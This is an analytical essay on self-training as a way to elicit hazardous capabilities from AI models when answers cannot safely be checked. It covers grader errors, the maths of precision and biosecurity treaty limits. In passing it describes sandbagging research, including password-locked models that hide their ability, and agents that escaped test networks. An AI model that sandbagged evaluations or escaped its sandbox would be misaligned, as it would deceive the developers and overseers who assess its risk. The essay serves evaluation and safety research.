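# Success signals for self-training on hazardous tasks that cannot be safely verified

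## Self-training as a way to measure what a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance with a biological or chemical weapon or an attack on a computer network. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and the results help them decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual reasoning. The developer decides what level of capability would make misuse possible and ties that level to a test score. If the model scores below that threshold, the developer argues that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, and that it needs no further safeguards.

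A low score on a test of a hazardous task is reassuring but hard to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have prompted it badly. The difference matters more as developers rely more on such results. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) says that safety cases, the arguments by which a developer justifies deploying a system, increasingly rest on capability evaluations. Yet current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

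### Why a first score can be too low

Capability elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate what the model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would produce such answers, where "reasonable" excludes a prompt that supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, it is very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

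Models perform below their actual ability for ordinary reasons. Their performance varies with the wording and format of a question, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Safety training widens the gap between performance and ability, since a model that refuses a whole class of questions may score close to zero on them even though people who get past the refusals can often still access its knowledge.

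Evaluators worry about determined users, who can rephrase a prompt, retry it and add software tools. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), these users can also train the model further. An evaluator can do the same in advance, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore aims its tests at the full capability an adversary could extract, and still treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers similarly obliges signatories to minimise under-elicitation and to match the abilities of likely misusers, and it lists further training among the methods, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*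 (2025). Even careful testing can underestimate what a model can do. *Guidelines for capability elicitation*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns that some limitations are easy to fix but never show up as a specific failure that a tester would notice.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning, which uses worked examples, the most widely adopted elicitation method. Much of the evidence for it comes from models that researchers handicapped on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the lost performance without the password. On tasks with long answers,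 such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) reports on a test model with a lock that was harder to remove, and on a coding task only fine-tuning worked. These results are encouraging, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a password lock may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises for other reasons.

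Supervised fine-tuning also needs good demonstrations. In the password experiments, when the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. Good demonstrations may not exist, because the model's hidden ability may exceed that of anyone who could write them. Evaluators can sometimes still recognise a good answer even when they could not write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which need only a judgement of each answer. They recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the poor demonstrations they started from were not too poor.

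### One round of the loop

In self-training, an evaluator samples a model's answers, trains the model on those judged successful, and repeats the process. Programming is a natural example because a computer can check the answers. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The evaluator holds a set of hidden tests, which are lists with known medians that the model never sees.

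The evaluator first has the model write many programs for each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) drew 64 per problem on 2,342 introductory problems from a public collection called APPS. The evaluator then runs every program against the hidden tests and keeps those that pass. Easy problems yield far more passing programs than hard ones and would dominate the training set, so Singh and colleagues kept at most ten per problem. Next, the evaluator trains the model on these programs as if an expert had written them, and the improved model writes a new batch for the next round. In Singh and colleagues' version, each round of training starts from the original model and uses the improved one only to generate programs, which limits how far the final model drifts from the original.

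The loop goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that ended in the right final answer, and trained on it. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation, but replaced STaR's right-or-wrong check with a numerical score that had to pass a rising threshold.

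In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one round of self-training to raise a small open model's first-attempt score on 470 unseen APPS problems from 20.4% to 25.5%. The model had already been lightly trained on 300 solutions. They sampled eight programs from it on each of 1,500 other problems, kept only those that passed every hidden test, and trained it on 1,300 of them. An evaluator who had stopped at the first score would have underestimated by a fifth what the model could do after one round. The gain came from selecting programs that passed, since the score did not move when they trained on the same number of programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test.

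Self-training is useful for measurement partly because the model writes all the new training material, and only the verdicts on it come from outside. If the evaluator trained on expert solutions instead, a higher score might reflect the experts' ability rather than the model's. Self-training doesn't remove this worry entirely, because it is hard to distinguish drawing out an ability from building one. After one round in the APPS experiment, the number of training problems with at least one passing program grew from 527 to 660. The model may have learned something new, or it may have been able to solve the additional problems already, but only often enough to show up in eighty samples per problem rather than eight.

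In self-training, a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. At the start, the model wrote no passing program for 973 of the 1,500 problems, so those contributed nothing. Zelikman and colleagues had already encountered this limit, which stalls the loop once the model stops solving new problems. A flat score after self-training is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because the model may only need more samples or a better starting point.

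### Filter, reward and final scorer

The success signal in self-training is whatever determines whether an answer counts as a success. In the loop above, the hidden tests are the success signal. They act as a filter, so only answers that pass them enter the training set.

Reinforcement learning uses the same verdicts differently. In one common form, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, and each answer gets a reward based on its verdict. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so it pushes the model away from rejected answers instead of discarding them.

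This matters because graders make mistakes. A grader is mistaken when its verdict differs from the ground truth, which is whether the answer would in fact work. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the grader counts as a success. If every hidden test for the median problem uses a list with an odd number of entries, a program that always returns the middle entry of the sorted list will pass, though it doesn't work for lists with an even number. A *false rejection* is a right answer that the grader counts as a failure, such as a correct program that prints "4.0" where the test expects "4". The original STaR filter allowed false acceptances by design, since it checked only the final answer and not the reasoning. For problems the model kept failing, Zelikman and colleagues also showed it the correct answer and had it reason backwards. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary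 experiments, they got substantially more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

How much an error in the signal matters depends on how the signal is used. Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct programs on every problem from a filter while keeping the training set the same size. The score on unseen problems moved by 0.03 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One correct program is about as good as another for training, so the remaining ones could replace those that were hidden. They then switched to reinforcement learning and marked only a quarter of the correct programs as failures. The model's own answers during training scored 0.608 on the undamaged tests, against 0.696 when it was trained with accurate verdicts. The model had received more training signal than before, but part of it steered the model away from programs that worked. It is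 less certain whether the damage carries over to new problems, because eight training runs per condition were too few to separate the two kinds of error there.

I would be careful with the filter result, too.

The experiment kept the number of answers per problem constant by design. A grader that rejects the only right answer to a hard problem removes that problem from training, and evaluators usually care most about the hard problems.

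The final scorer is the grader that measures the model after training, and it may or may not be the same as the filter. Singh and colleagues used hidden tests for both jobs but took the final score on problems not used in training. The model's coding score on the training problems rose with each round, but on the separate problems most of the gain came in the first round and the score then fell, probably because the model had overfitted to a small set of problems.

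Fresh problems guard against memorisation but not against a fault in the grader, which will be present on the new problems too. Gulcehre and colleagues filtered translations with a learned scoring model and reported most of their results as scores from that same model, so a quirk in the scorer could have raised the scores of both the training data and the final outputs. Their more persuasive evidence comes from human raters, who judged the translations better than those of a conventionally trained baseline.

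Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. A model wrote small video games from a short design brief, and the filter checked only that each game launched without errors. Over three rounds, the launch rate on unfamiliar kinds of game rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. A separate judge, which had no role in training, found that the share of games that both launched and implemented the brief rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. Both are real improvements, but an evaluator who took the final launch rate for the rate of games that meet their brief would overstate the model's ability about threefold.

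Each of these experiments had some easy and harmless way to check answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests training without one. The tasks were logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, whereas a plain filter would keep only the better ones. A small model solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. Training raised this to between 40.7% and 44.8%, depending on the procedure, when the model judged its own answers, and to 53.3% when the answers were judged against the true solutions. A larger model did almost as well with its own judgements (52.8%) as with the true solutions (53.6%), so self-judgement can sometimes work. For the small model, an evaluator without the solutions would have underestimated what it could do by roughly 8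 to 13 points.

Qi and colleagues could measure that shortfall only because the puzzles have exact solutions, which provided the final score even when training did not use them. A biological, chemical or offensive cyber task may offer no such check, leaving the evaluator with neither a filter for training nor a way to score the final model. When hidden tests would be dangerous to run, the evaluator needs something to replace them.

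## Why the true outcome cannot be checked

An evaluator can safely run a program to check whether it returns the right median. With a hazardous task, carrying out the answer can cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to prevent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the standard example of an amateur trying to build a biological weapon with an AI model. Evaluators cannot safely observe whether the amateur succeeds, so they check whether the model helps with a multiple-choice test instead. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends safe proxy tasks for the same reason, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.

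### What "cannot safely be verified" means

People who train models often divide tasks into easy and hard to verify. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares this to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because "hard" covers several unrelated difficulties. These difficulties need different remedies. An evaluator can wait for a slow check, and can raise money for an expensive one or check only a sample. If nobody knows the answer, more research may help, but none of these remedies makes a dangerous check safer.

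An evaluator *cannot safely verify* an answer when some real test would settle whether the answer works, but every such test available to the evaluator would either expose people to serious harm without their consent or create the means of causing such harm. This definition excludes cases where no test would settle the matter and cases where a harmless test would settle it but is slow or expensive.

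A task can have all the properties that usually make verification easy and still be unsafe to verify, so safety is easy to overlook. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists properties that make a task easy to verify, including general agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, and little noise in the result.

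Four cases show where the definition draws the line.

Checking a proof of a hard theorem may take specialists months and may be expensive, but it is safe. They can go through the proof line by line even if the theorem was previously an open question, and if the proof is wrong, they have only wasted time.

Under the definition, a year-long drug trial is a safe way to verify, even though it is slow and expensive and trials sometimes injure people. The participants have agreed to a risk that someone explained to them, and the investigators can stop early if the drug proves harmful. Without the clause about agreement, the definition would count much of clinical medicine as impossible to verify safely.

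A prohibited laboratory procedure is unsafe to verify because a successful test leaves the laboratory holding something dangerous, even though the test might be quick, cheap and unambiguous for a well-equipped laboratory. Better answers are also more dangerous to test, since a wrong procedure may produce nothing. A filter built on real tests would therefore be most dangerous on the answers it accepted, and would become more dangerous as the model improved.

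Testing an attack on a live network is fast and cheap, and the result is usually clear, but it is unsafe because other people own the network and depend on it. Testing the same attack on a sealed copy harms nobody, but the evaluator then has to judge how closely the copy matches the real network. So whether an answer is safe to verify depends on who tests it and what they test it on, as well as on the task.

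### Three hazards, and the one that a stand-in removes

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether trainee locksmiths could open a certain type of safe, but will not let them touch one. The trainees write out their methods, and the examiner marks them against an answer key. The answer key is still a set of instructions for opening the safe, and the highest-scoring answers probably are too. If the trainees practised until their marks rose, more people can now open the safe too.

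Self-training on a hazardous task has three hazards: carrying out the answer, writing down a correct answer key, and possessing the trained model together with the answers that the filter accepted. Replacing the real test with a grader that compares each answer with a specialist's reference removes only the first hazard.

For some tasks, the answer key is a hazard because a complete description of a correct answer is itself a usable answer. Programming mostly avoids this problem, since hidden tests can recognise a working program without containing one, but a grader that relies on a specialist's written solution does not. Test designers already take precautions. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a question set whose makers filtered out sensitive information before publishing it, so that the test would not become a source of harmful information. Meta's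 *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates public biology tests from private ones that map directly to harmful agents or to deliberate proxies for them. But filtering tends to remove the questions closest to the dangerous ability, and outsiders cannot check the marking on a private test.

Using human graders does not avoid the problem. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists estimate the chance that written plans would succeed. This avoids testing the plans in reality, but the sensitive documents still exist.

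The trained model and its accepted answers are the hazard most specific to self-training. An ordinary test doesn't change the model, but successful self-training makes it better at the hazardous task and leaves the evaluator with a file of its most promising attempts. The evaluator doesn't know which of those attempts would work, and so has to secure every accepted answer as if it were correct, but can't assume that any of them is correct when estimating the model's capability.

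A harmless substitute task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, is safer to check because its answer key and the answers that the filter accepts are all harmless. The trained model may still be dangerous, however. The substitute is useful only if it draws on the same skills as the hazardous task, and the more it does, the more practice on it may improve performance on the hazardous task. An evaluator who is sure that the training added no dangerous ability therefore has reason to doubt that the substitute measured any.

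### What the law permits

Two treaties limit what a laboratory may do to check a model's answer. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations' disarmament office, members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or to help anyone else acquire them. The ban on biological agents and toxins covers only types and quantities that have no justification for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes, according to ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

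The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Article II of the treaty, in the text published by OPCW, the organisation that administers it, treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, explains that the condition on type and quantity guards against abuse of the condition on intent. The permitted purposes are:

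- peaceful ones, such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine
- protective ones, meaning those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons"
- military ones that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Even if testing a model's answers counted as protective work, the treaty would still restrict where an evaluator could make the most tightly controlled chemicals. An evaluator might argue that the testing is protective because it aims to stop the model from helping an attacker, but the treaty's definition does not mention AI, and it is debatable whether measuring a model is "directly related" to protection. The treaty's verification rules, set out in FAS's copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, confine protective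 production of these chemicals to facilities that the state has approved and declared, and that inspectors visit. The rules are lighter for laboratories making small amounts for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, but they expressly exclude protective work from that exemption.

These rules also apply to private companies through national law. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that every member state must criminalise whatever the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits states from doing. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires each state to take measures to prevent prohibited activity within its territory. The legal risk extends beyond laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers may inadvertently break national security laws or one of the two treaties merely by carrying out or publishing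 a study of AI assistance in weapons development.

Even a lawful laboratory test would make a poor filter, because self-training requires checking so many outputs. Singh and colleagues' programming experiment produced almost 150,000 programs to check in a single round. A computer can run that many programs, but no inspected laboratory could carry out nearly that many procedures.

The legality of a cyber test depends mainly on permission. Section 1 of the United Kingdom's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The offence does not require the person to gain access or cause damage. An evaluator who knowingly tried a thousand model-written attacks on a stranger's server could therefore break the law even with the attacks that failed. Running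 the same commands on the evaluator's own machines, or within the limits of an owner's permission, would not be unauthorised access. The knowledge requirement is harder to apply when an agent leaves its test network without the evaluator intending it, as has happened in tests where agents reached real systems.

### How far each domain can be checked without the real test

Biology, chemistry and cyber all have questions that an evaluator can mark on paper, but they differ in how much a computer can check beyond that.

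| Domain | On paper | In simulation | Only in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Factual knowledge; whether a plan is coherent | Whether code works against a copy of a system | Whether it works against an unfamiliar system that people are defending |
| Chemistry | Factual knowledge; whether an equation balances | Some properties of a substance, approximately | Whether a procedure works in a particular person's hands |
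| Biology | Factual knowledge; known mistakes in a written protocol | Some features of a design, approximately | Whether a living system behaves as predicted, and whether a procedure works in a particular person's hands |

Outcomes are much easier to check in cyber, because a program in a sealed test network is still a real program, and the evaluator can automatically record whether it gets into the target machine. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a series of dangerous-capability evaluations that counted a capability as shown only when the model completed a task in a monitored environment. They covered cyber offence, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. Biology and chemistry are missing from that list, and it is hard to see how an evaluator could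 have added them under the same requirement.

In cyber, the remaining gap is between the copy and the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot see it. It adds that most tests cover isolated skills rather than a whole attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of helping with cyberattacks. It requires the test tasks to reflect real conditions and relies on experiments and expert judgement to show that they do.

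Outcomes in biology are much harder to check. Some laboratory knowledge can be tested on paper. BioLP-Bench, one of the tests used on Nova Premier, has 800 items based on 11 real laboratory protocols and scores a model on finding and correcting mistakes in them. But computer predictions are a weak guide to whether an untried procedure would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated protein designs often fail to function as intended, so researchers have to test them in reality to find the ones that work. Legitimate research allows such testing, but hazardous procedures cannot be safely tested this way.

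Chemistry probably falls in between. Arithmetic and reference data can answer more of a chemical question than of a biological one, but they can't show whether someone would get the procedure to work in a laboratory. The evidence is thinner here because, according to the same report, evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

Without a real test, it is also hard to tell how good the proxy is. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for success on the dangerous task. If the model could take another route that nobody foresaw, failure on the proxy shows little about whether it can do the dangerous task. Cyber evaluators can look for such routes by building more realistic simulations and seeing whether the results change. In biology and chemistry, the best available method is probably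 the one Vaccaro and colleagues propose, which is to show that performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar harmless tasks before extending the prediction to the task of concern. That last step is still an extrapolation, because nobody can safely collect the result that would confirm it.

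## Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers

Any grader that replaces a real test will make mistakes, and two rates describe how often. The *true-acceptance rate*, T, is the share of right answers that the grader accepts. The *false-acceptance rate*, F, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect grader has T = 1 and F = 0, while a grader that tosses a coin has T = F = 0.5.

These two rates do not settle how good the training set will be. That also depends on the *base rate*, p, which is the share of the model's answers that are right before any filtering. Of all the answers, a fraction pT are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)F are wrong and accepted. The filter's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, is therefore:

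precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

### When right answers are rare

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and the grader accepts 90% of right answers (T = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (F = 0.1). If 5% of the answers are right, the grader accepts 45 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the training set is right. If 1% of the answers are right, it accepts 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, and that share falls to 8%.

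| Base rate | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but the lower rows contain so many wrong answers that a tenth of them outnumber all the right ones. Evaluators of hazardous capabilities should probably expect low base rates, because they most want to know about tasks that the model can barely do.

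The size of the training set is a poor indicator of the share of its answers that are wrong. The filter accepts 140 answers at a base rate of 5%, 108 at 1%, and about 100 if the model cannot do the task.

Reducing false acceptances improves precision much more than reducing false rejections. Filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by T/F, where T is the share of right answers accepted and F is the share of wrong answers accepted. If 5% of answers are right, raising T from 0.9 to 1 lifts precision only from 32% to 34%, but cutting F from 0.1 to 0.01 lifts it to 83%. If 1% are right, a grader with T = 0.9 must accept no more than about one in a thousand wrong answers to reach 90% precision.

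Few graders of open-ended answers are likely to be that strict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader errors in training. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If only 5% of answers were right to begin with, a grader with the language model's error rates would accept a set of answers of which only about 12% were right.

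### Adding a second grader

An evaluator could keep only the answers that two graders both accept. Suppose the second grader has the same rates as the first and makes its errors independently. At a base rate of 5%, it would accept about 40.5 of the 45 right answers and 9.5 of the 95 wrong answers that the first grader accepted, which would raise precision from 32% to 81%. At a base rate of 1%, precision would rise from 8% to 45%.

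If the second grader makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts the same 45 right answers and the same 95 wrong ones, so adding it does not improve precision. Most real pairs fall in between. If the second grader accepted 90% of those right answers and half of those wrong ones, precision would be 46%.

Language models used as graders seem to share many of their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. A second grader that works differently, such as one that runs a program when the first only reads it, is more likely to make different mistakes. On a hazardous task, though, the evaluator can't easily check whether the errors are independent, since two graders may both accept an answer because it is right or because they made the same mistake.

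### Answers accepted after many failures

When a model rarely solves a problem, the obvious remedy is to sample more answers. But an answer accepted only after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong than one accepted straight away. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive this from the formula for precision. They assume that the grader never rejects a right answer, so T = 1, and take p to be the model's chance of solving one particular problem. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong is then:

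(1 − p)F / (p + (1 − p)F)

The number of attempts is evidence about p, although it does not appear in the formula. If the grader accepts the model's first answer, the model can probably solve the problem. If it accepts one answer in eight, p is probably low, but the grader's chance of accepting any given wrong answer is unchanged.

Because p is uncertain, Rao and colleagues start by treating every value as equally likely, then update on the observed attempts. They prove that when the grader has accepted exactly one attempt, the expected chance of error rises with the number of attempts, N. It equals NF / (1 + NF). With F = 0.1, it is 17% after two attempts, 29% after four, 44% after eight and 62% after sixteen. The figures would be higher if the evaluator already expected the model to find the task hard, because low values of p would then be more likely from the start.

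They also tested the prediction on mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote up to eight answers per problem, and a checker compared each final answer with the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematicians with doctorates then re-graded 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. They judged 28% of the answers wrong when the problem took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight.

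The rise from 28% to 49% is probably not due to chance in sampling, though the step from 28% to 35% could be. Only one mathematician graded each answer, so the experiment did not measure how often mathematicians would disagree. The checker compared final answers with a key, so many of the "wrong" answers were presumably correct results reached by faulty reasoning. Two language models that re-graded larger samples found the same trend but far fewer errors, 24.4% and 12.6% in the hardest group. An evaluator who used such a model to audit a filter could therefore badly underestimate the filter's errors.

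It is less clear how much these extra errors harm training. Rao and colleagues trained a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, always using 5,000 pairs. The model scored 21.3% when they sampled two answers per problem and 21.4% when they sampled sixteen. In another test, they replaced a fifth of the answer key with zeros. The model matched the false entries in 28.1% of cases with sixteen answers per problem, and in 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds, the model trained with sixteen answers per problem scored 19.1%, while the one trained with two scored 12.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute the lower score to too few useful examples.

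Extra attempts help most when the filter is strict. In programming experiments, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the training set the same size. The score on unseen problems rose by 1.62 percentage points when the filter accepted only programs that passed every hidden test. When it accepted only programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the gain was 0.31 points, indistinguishable from zero.

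### What each kind of error costs a filter

To measure how much wrong answers harm training, Zhou and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in precision, the share of programs that passed every hidden test. Each set covered the same programming problems and contained 1,300 accepted answers. To lower precision, they replaced correct programs with wrong but syntactically valid ones for the same problems. For each level of precision, they trained the model 23 times with different random seeds and tested it on 470 unseen problems.

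| Precision of the training set | Gain in score (points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain fell almost exactly in proportion to precision. Zhou and colleagues fixed their method on the first 150 of the 470 problems before analyzing the rest, and the pattern held on the later problems alone. If it also held in the example with a 5% base rate, a training set in which 32% of the answers were correct would produce about a third of the gain from a fully correct one. The evaluator would see a small improvement and might conclude that the model had little hidden ability.

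In a second experiment comparing the two kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 answers per problem and built several training sets of 944 answers. Each problem contributed the same number of answers to every set. Hiding three quarters of the right answers changed the score by only 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong answers lowered it by 1.58 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.23).

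Zhou and colleagues tested whether wrong answers do damage only by taking the place of right ones. They filled the same quarter of the training set with duplicates of the remaining right answers instead, and this didn't measurably lower the score. The model trained on the set with wrong answers scored 2.57 points lower than the model trained on the set with duplicates, so the wrong answers themselves caused the harm.

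False rejections lower precision when the filter also accepts some wrong answers. In this experiment it accepted none, so every accepted answer was still right when right answers were hidden. In the example with a 5% base rate, if the grader rejects three quarters of the right answers it would otherwise have accepted, but still accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, the filter keeps about 11 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Precision falls from 32% to 11%. A stricter pass mark improves precision only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

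False rejections may also be concentrated on the hardest problems, where they do the most harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

How wrong the accepted answers are probably matters too. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model only on programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, its score still rose by 2.11 points. If gains were strictly proportional to the precision of the training set, there would have been none, because that set's precision was zero. Nearly right programs evidently contain something worth learning, but a plausible but useless answer to a hazardous task might not.

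These results come from programming tasks and a fairly small model, and the lowest precision tested was 25%. At 8% precision, as in the example with a 1% base rate, the gain could be less than proportional, or training could make the model worse. Zhou and colleagues also used wrong answers only for problems that had right answers to replace. A filter for a very hard task would accept wrong answers to problems the model had never answered correctly, so the model would have only mistakes to learn from on those problems.

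### When the verdict is a reward

In reinforcement learning, rejected answers also affect the model, so *Youden's index* is a more useful summary of the grader than precision. The index, J = T − F, is the grader's chance of accepting a right answer minus its chance of accepting a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

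Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* why the sign of J should decide whether training helps. They analyse GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method described earlier. In the simplest version of their model, every answer is either right or wrong, and an accepted answer earns a reward of 1.

A right answer earns T on average and a wrong one earns F. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The subtraction changes both kinds of answer equally, so right answers end up ahead of wrong ones by J/σ on average. If p is the chance of a right answer, training then changes p at the rate:

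dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The positive constant η sets the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, falls towards zero if J is negative, and doesn't change systematically if J is zero. A model that never produces a right answer stays at p = 0, however good the grader is.

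So a grader can be a poor filter and still give reinforcement learning a useful signal. With T = 0.9, F = 0.1 and a base rate of 1%, 92% of the accepted answers are wrong, but J is 0.8. Right answers receive far more reward on average than wrong ones, and training can use that difference.

Rad and colleagues predict that while J is positive, errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. They tested this by adding artificial errors while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. The model's score on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

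The rate of learning still matters to an evaluator with a limited budget. Under the equation, the grader in the example slows learning by a factor of 1.25 compared with a perfect grader when half the answers are right. The factor is about 2 at a base rate of 5% and almost 4 at 1%. Learning is already slow at low base rates because of the p² term, so an evaluator could easily mistake slow learning in a short training run for a lack of ability.

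More training may not close the gap either. Many training setups penalise the model for drifting too far from its original version, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the final accuracy itself then depends on J.

Two graders with the same J can also produce models that perform differently. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, models trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the verdicts were accurate. At J = 0.75, Zhou and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction during training, when the model's own answers scored 0.629 with false acceptances and 0.608 with false rejections.

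Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the difference to groups in which every answer gets the same verdict. The model learns nothing from these groups, because no answer scores above or below the average. With accurate verdicts, they made up 48.8% of all groups. False rejections cut the share to 14.1% by marking some answers wrong in groups where all were correct, which pushed the model away from working programs. False acceptances cut the share only to 36.7%, and they can't damage all-correct groups, which contain no wrong answers to accept.

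The base rate of right answers may explain why the two experiments disagree. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the speed of learning depends on both J and σ, and σ depends on the base rate. At J = 0.75 and a base rate of 5%, a grader whose only errors are false acceptances trains the model less than half as fast as one whose only errors are false rejections. At a base rate of 95%, the order reverses. Zhou and colleagues chose problems that the model already solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and it was right more than half the time during training. Rad and colleagues' model was right much less often. For hazardous tasks with low base rates, false acceptances therefore probably do more harm than false rejections in reinforcement learning too.

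### How much random error training can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted the rewards while training an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed every verdict in some groups of answers to the same problem. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the average score over two late checkpoints stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% baseline. It stayed within about two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

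Those numbers support only limited conclusions. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the test set had only 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues write that their estimates do not establish a general threshold, although Zhou and colleagues cite the work as evidence that up to 15% noise is tolerable.

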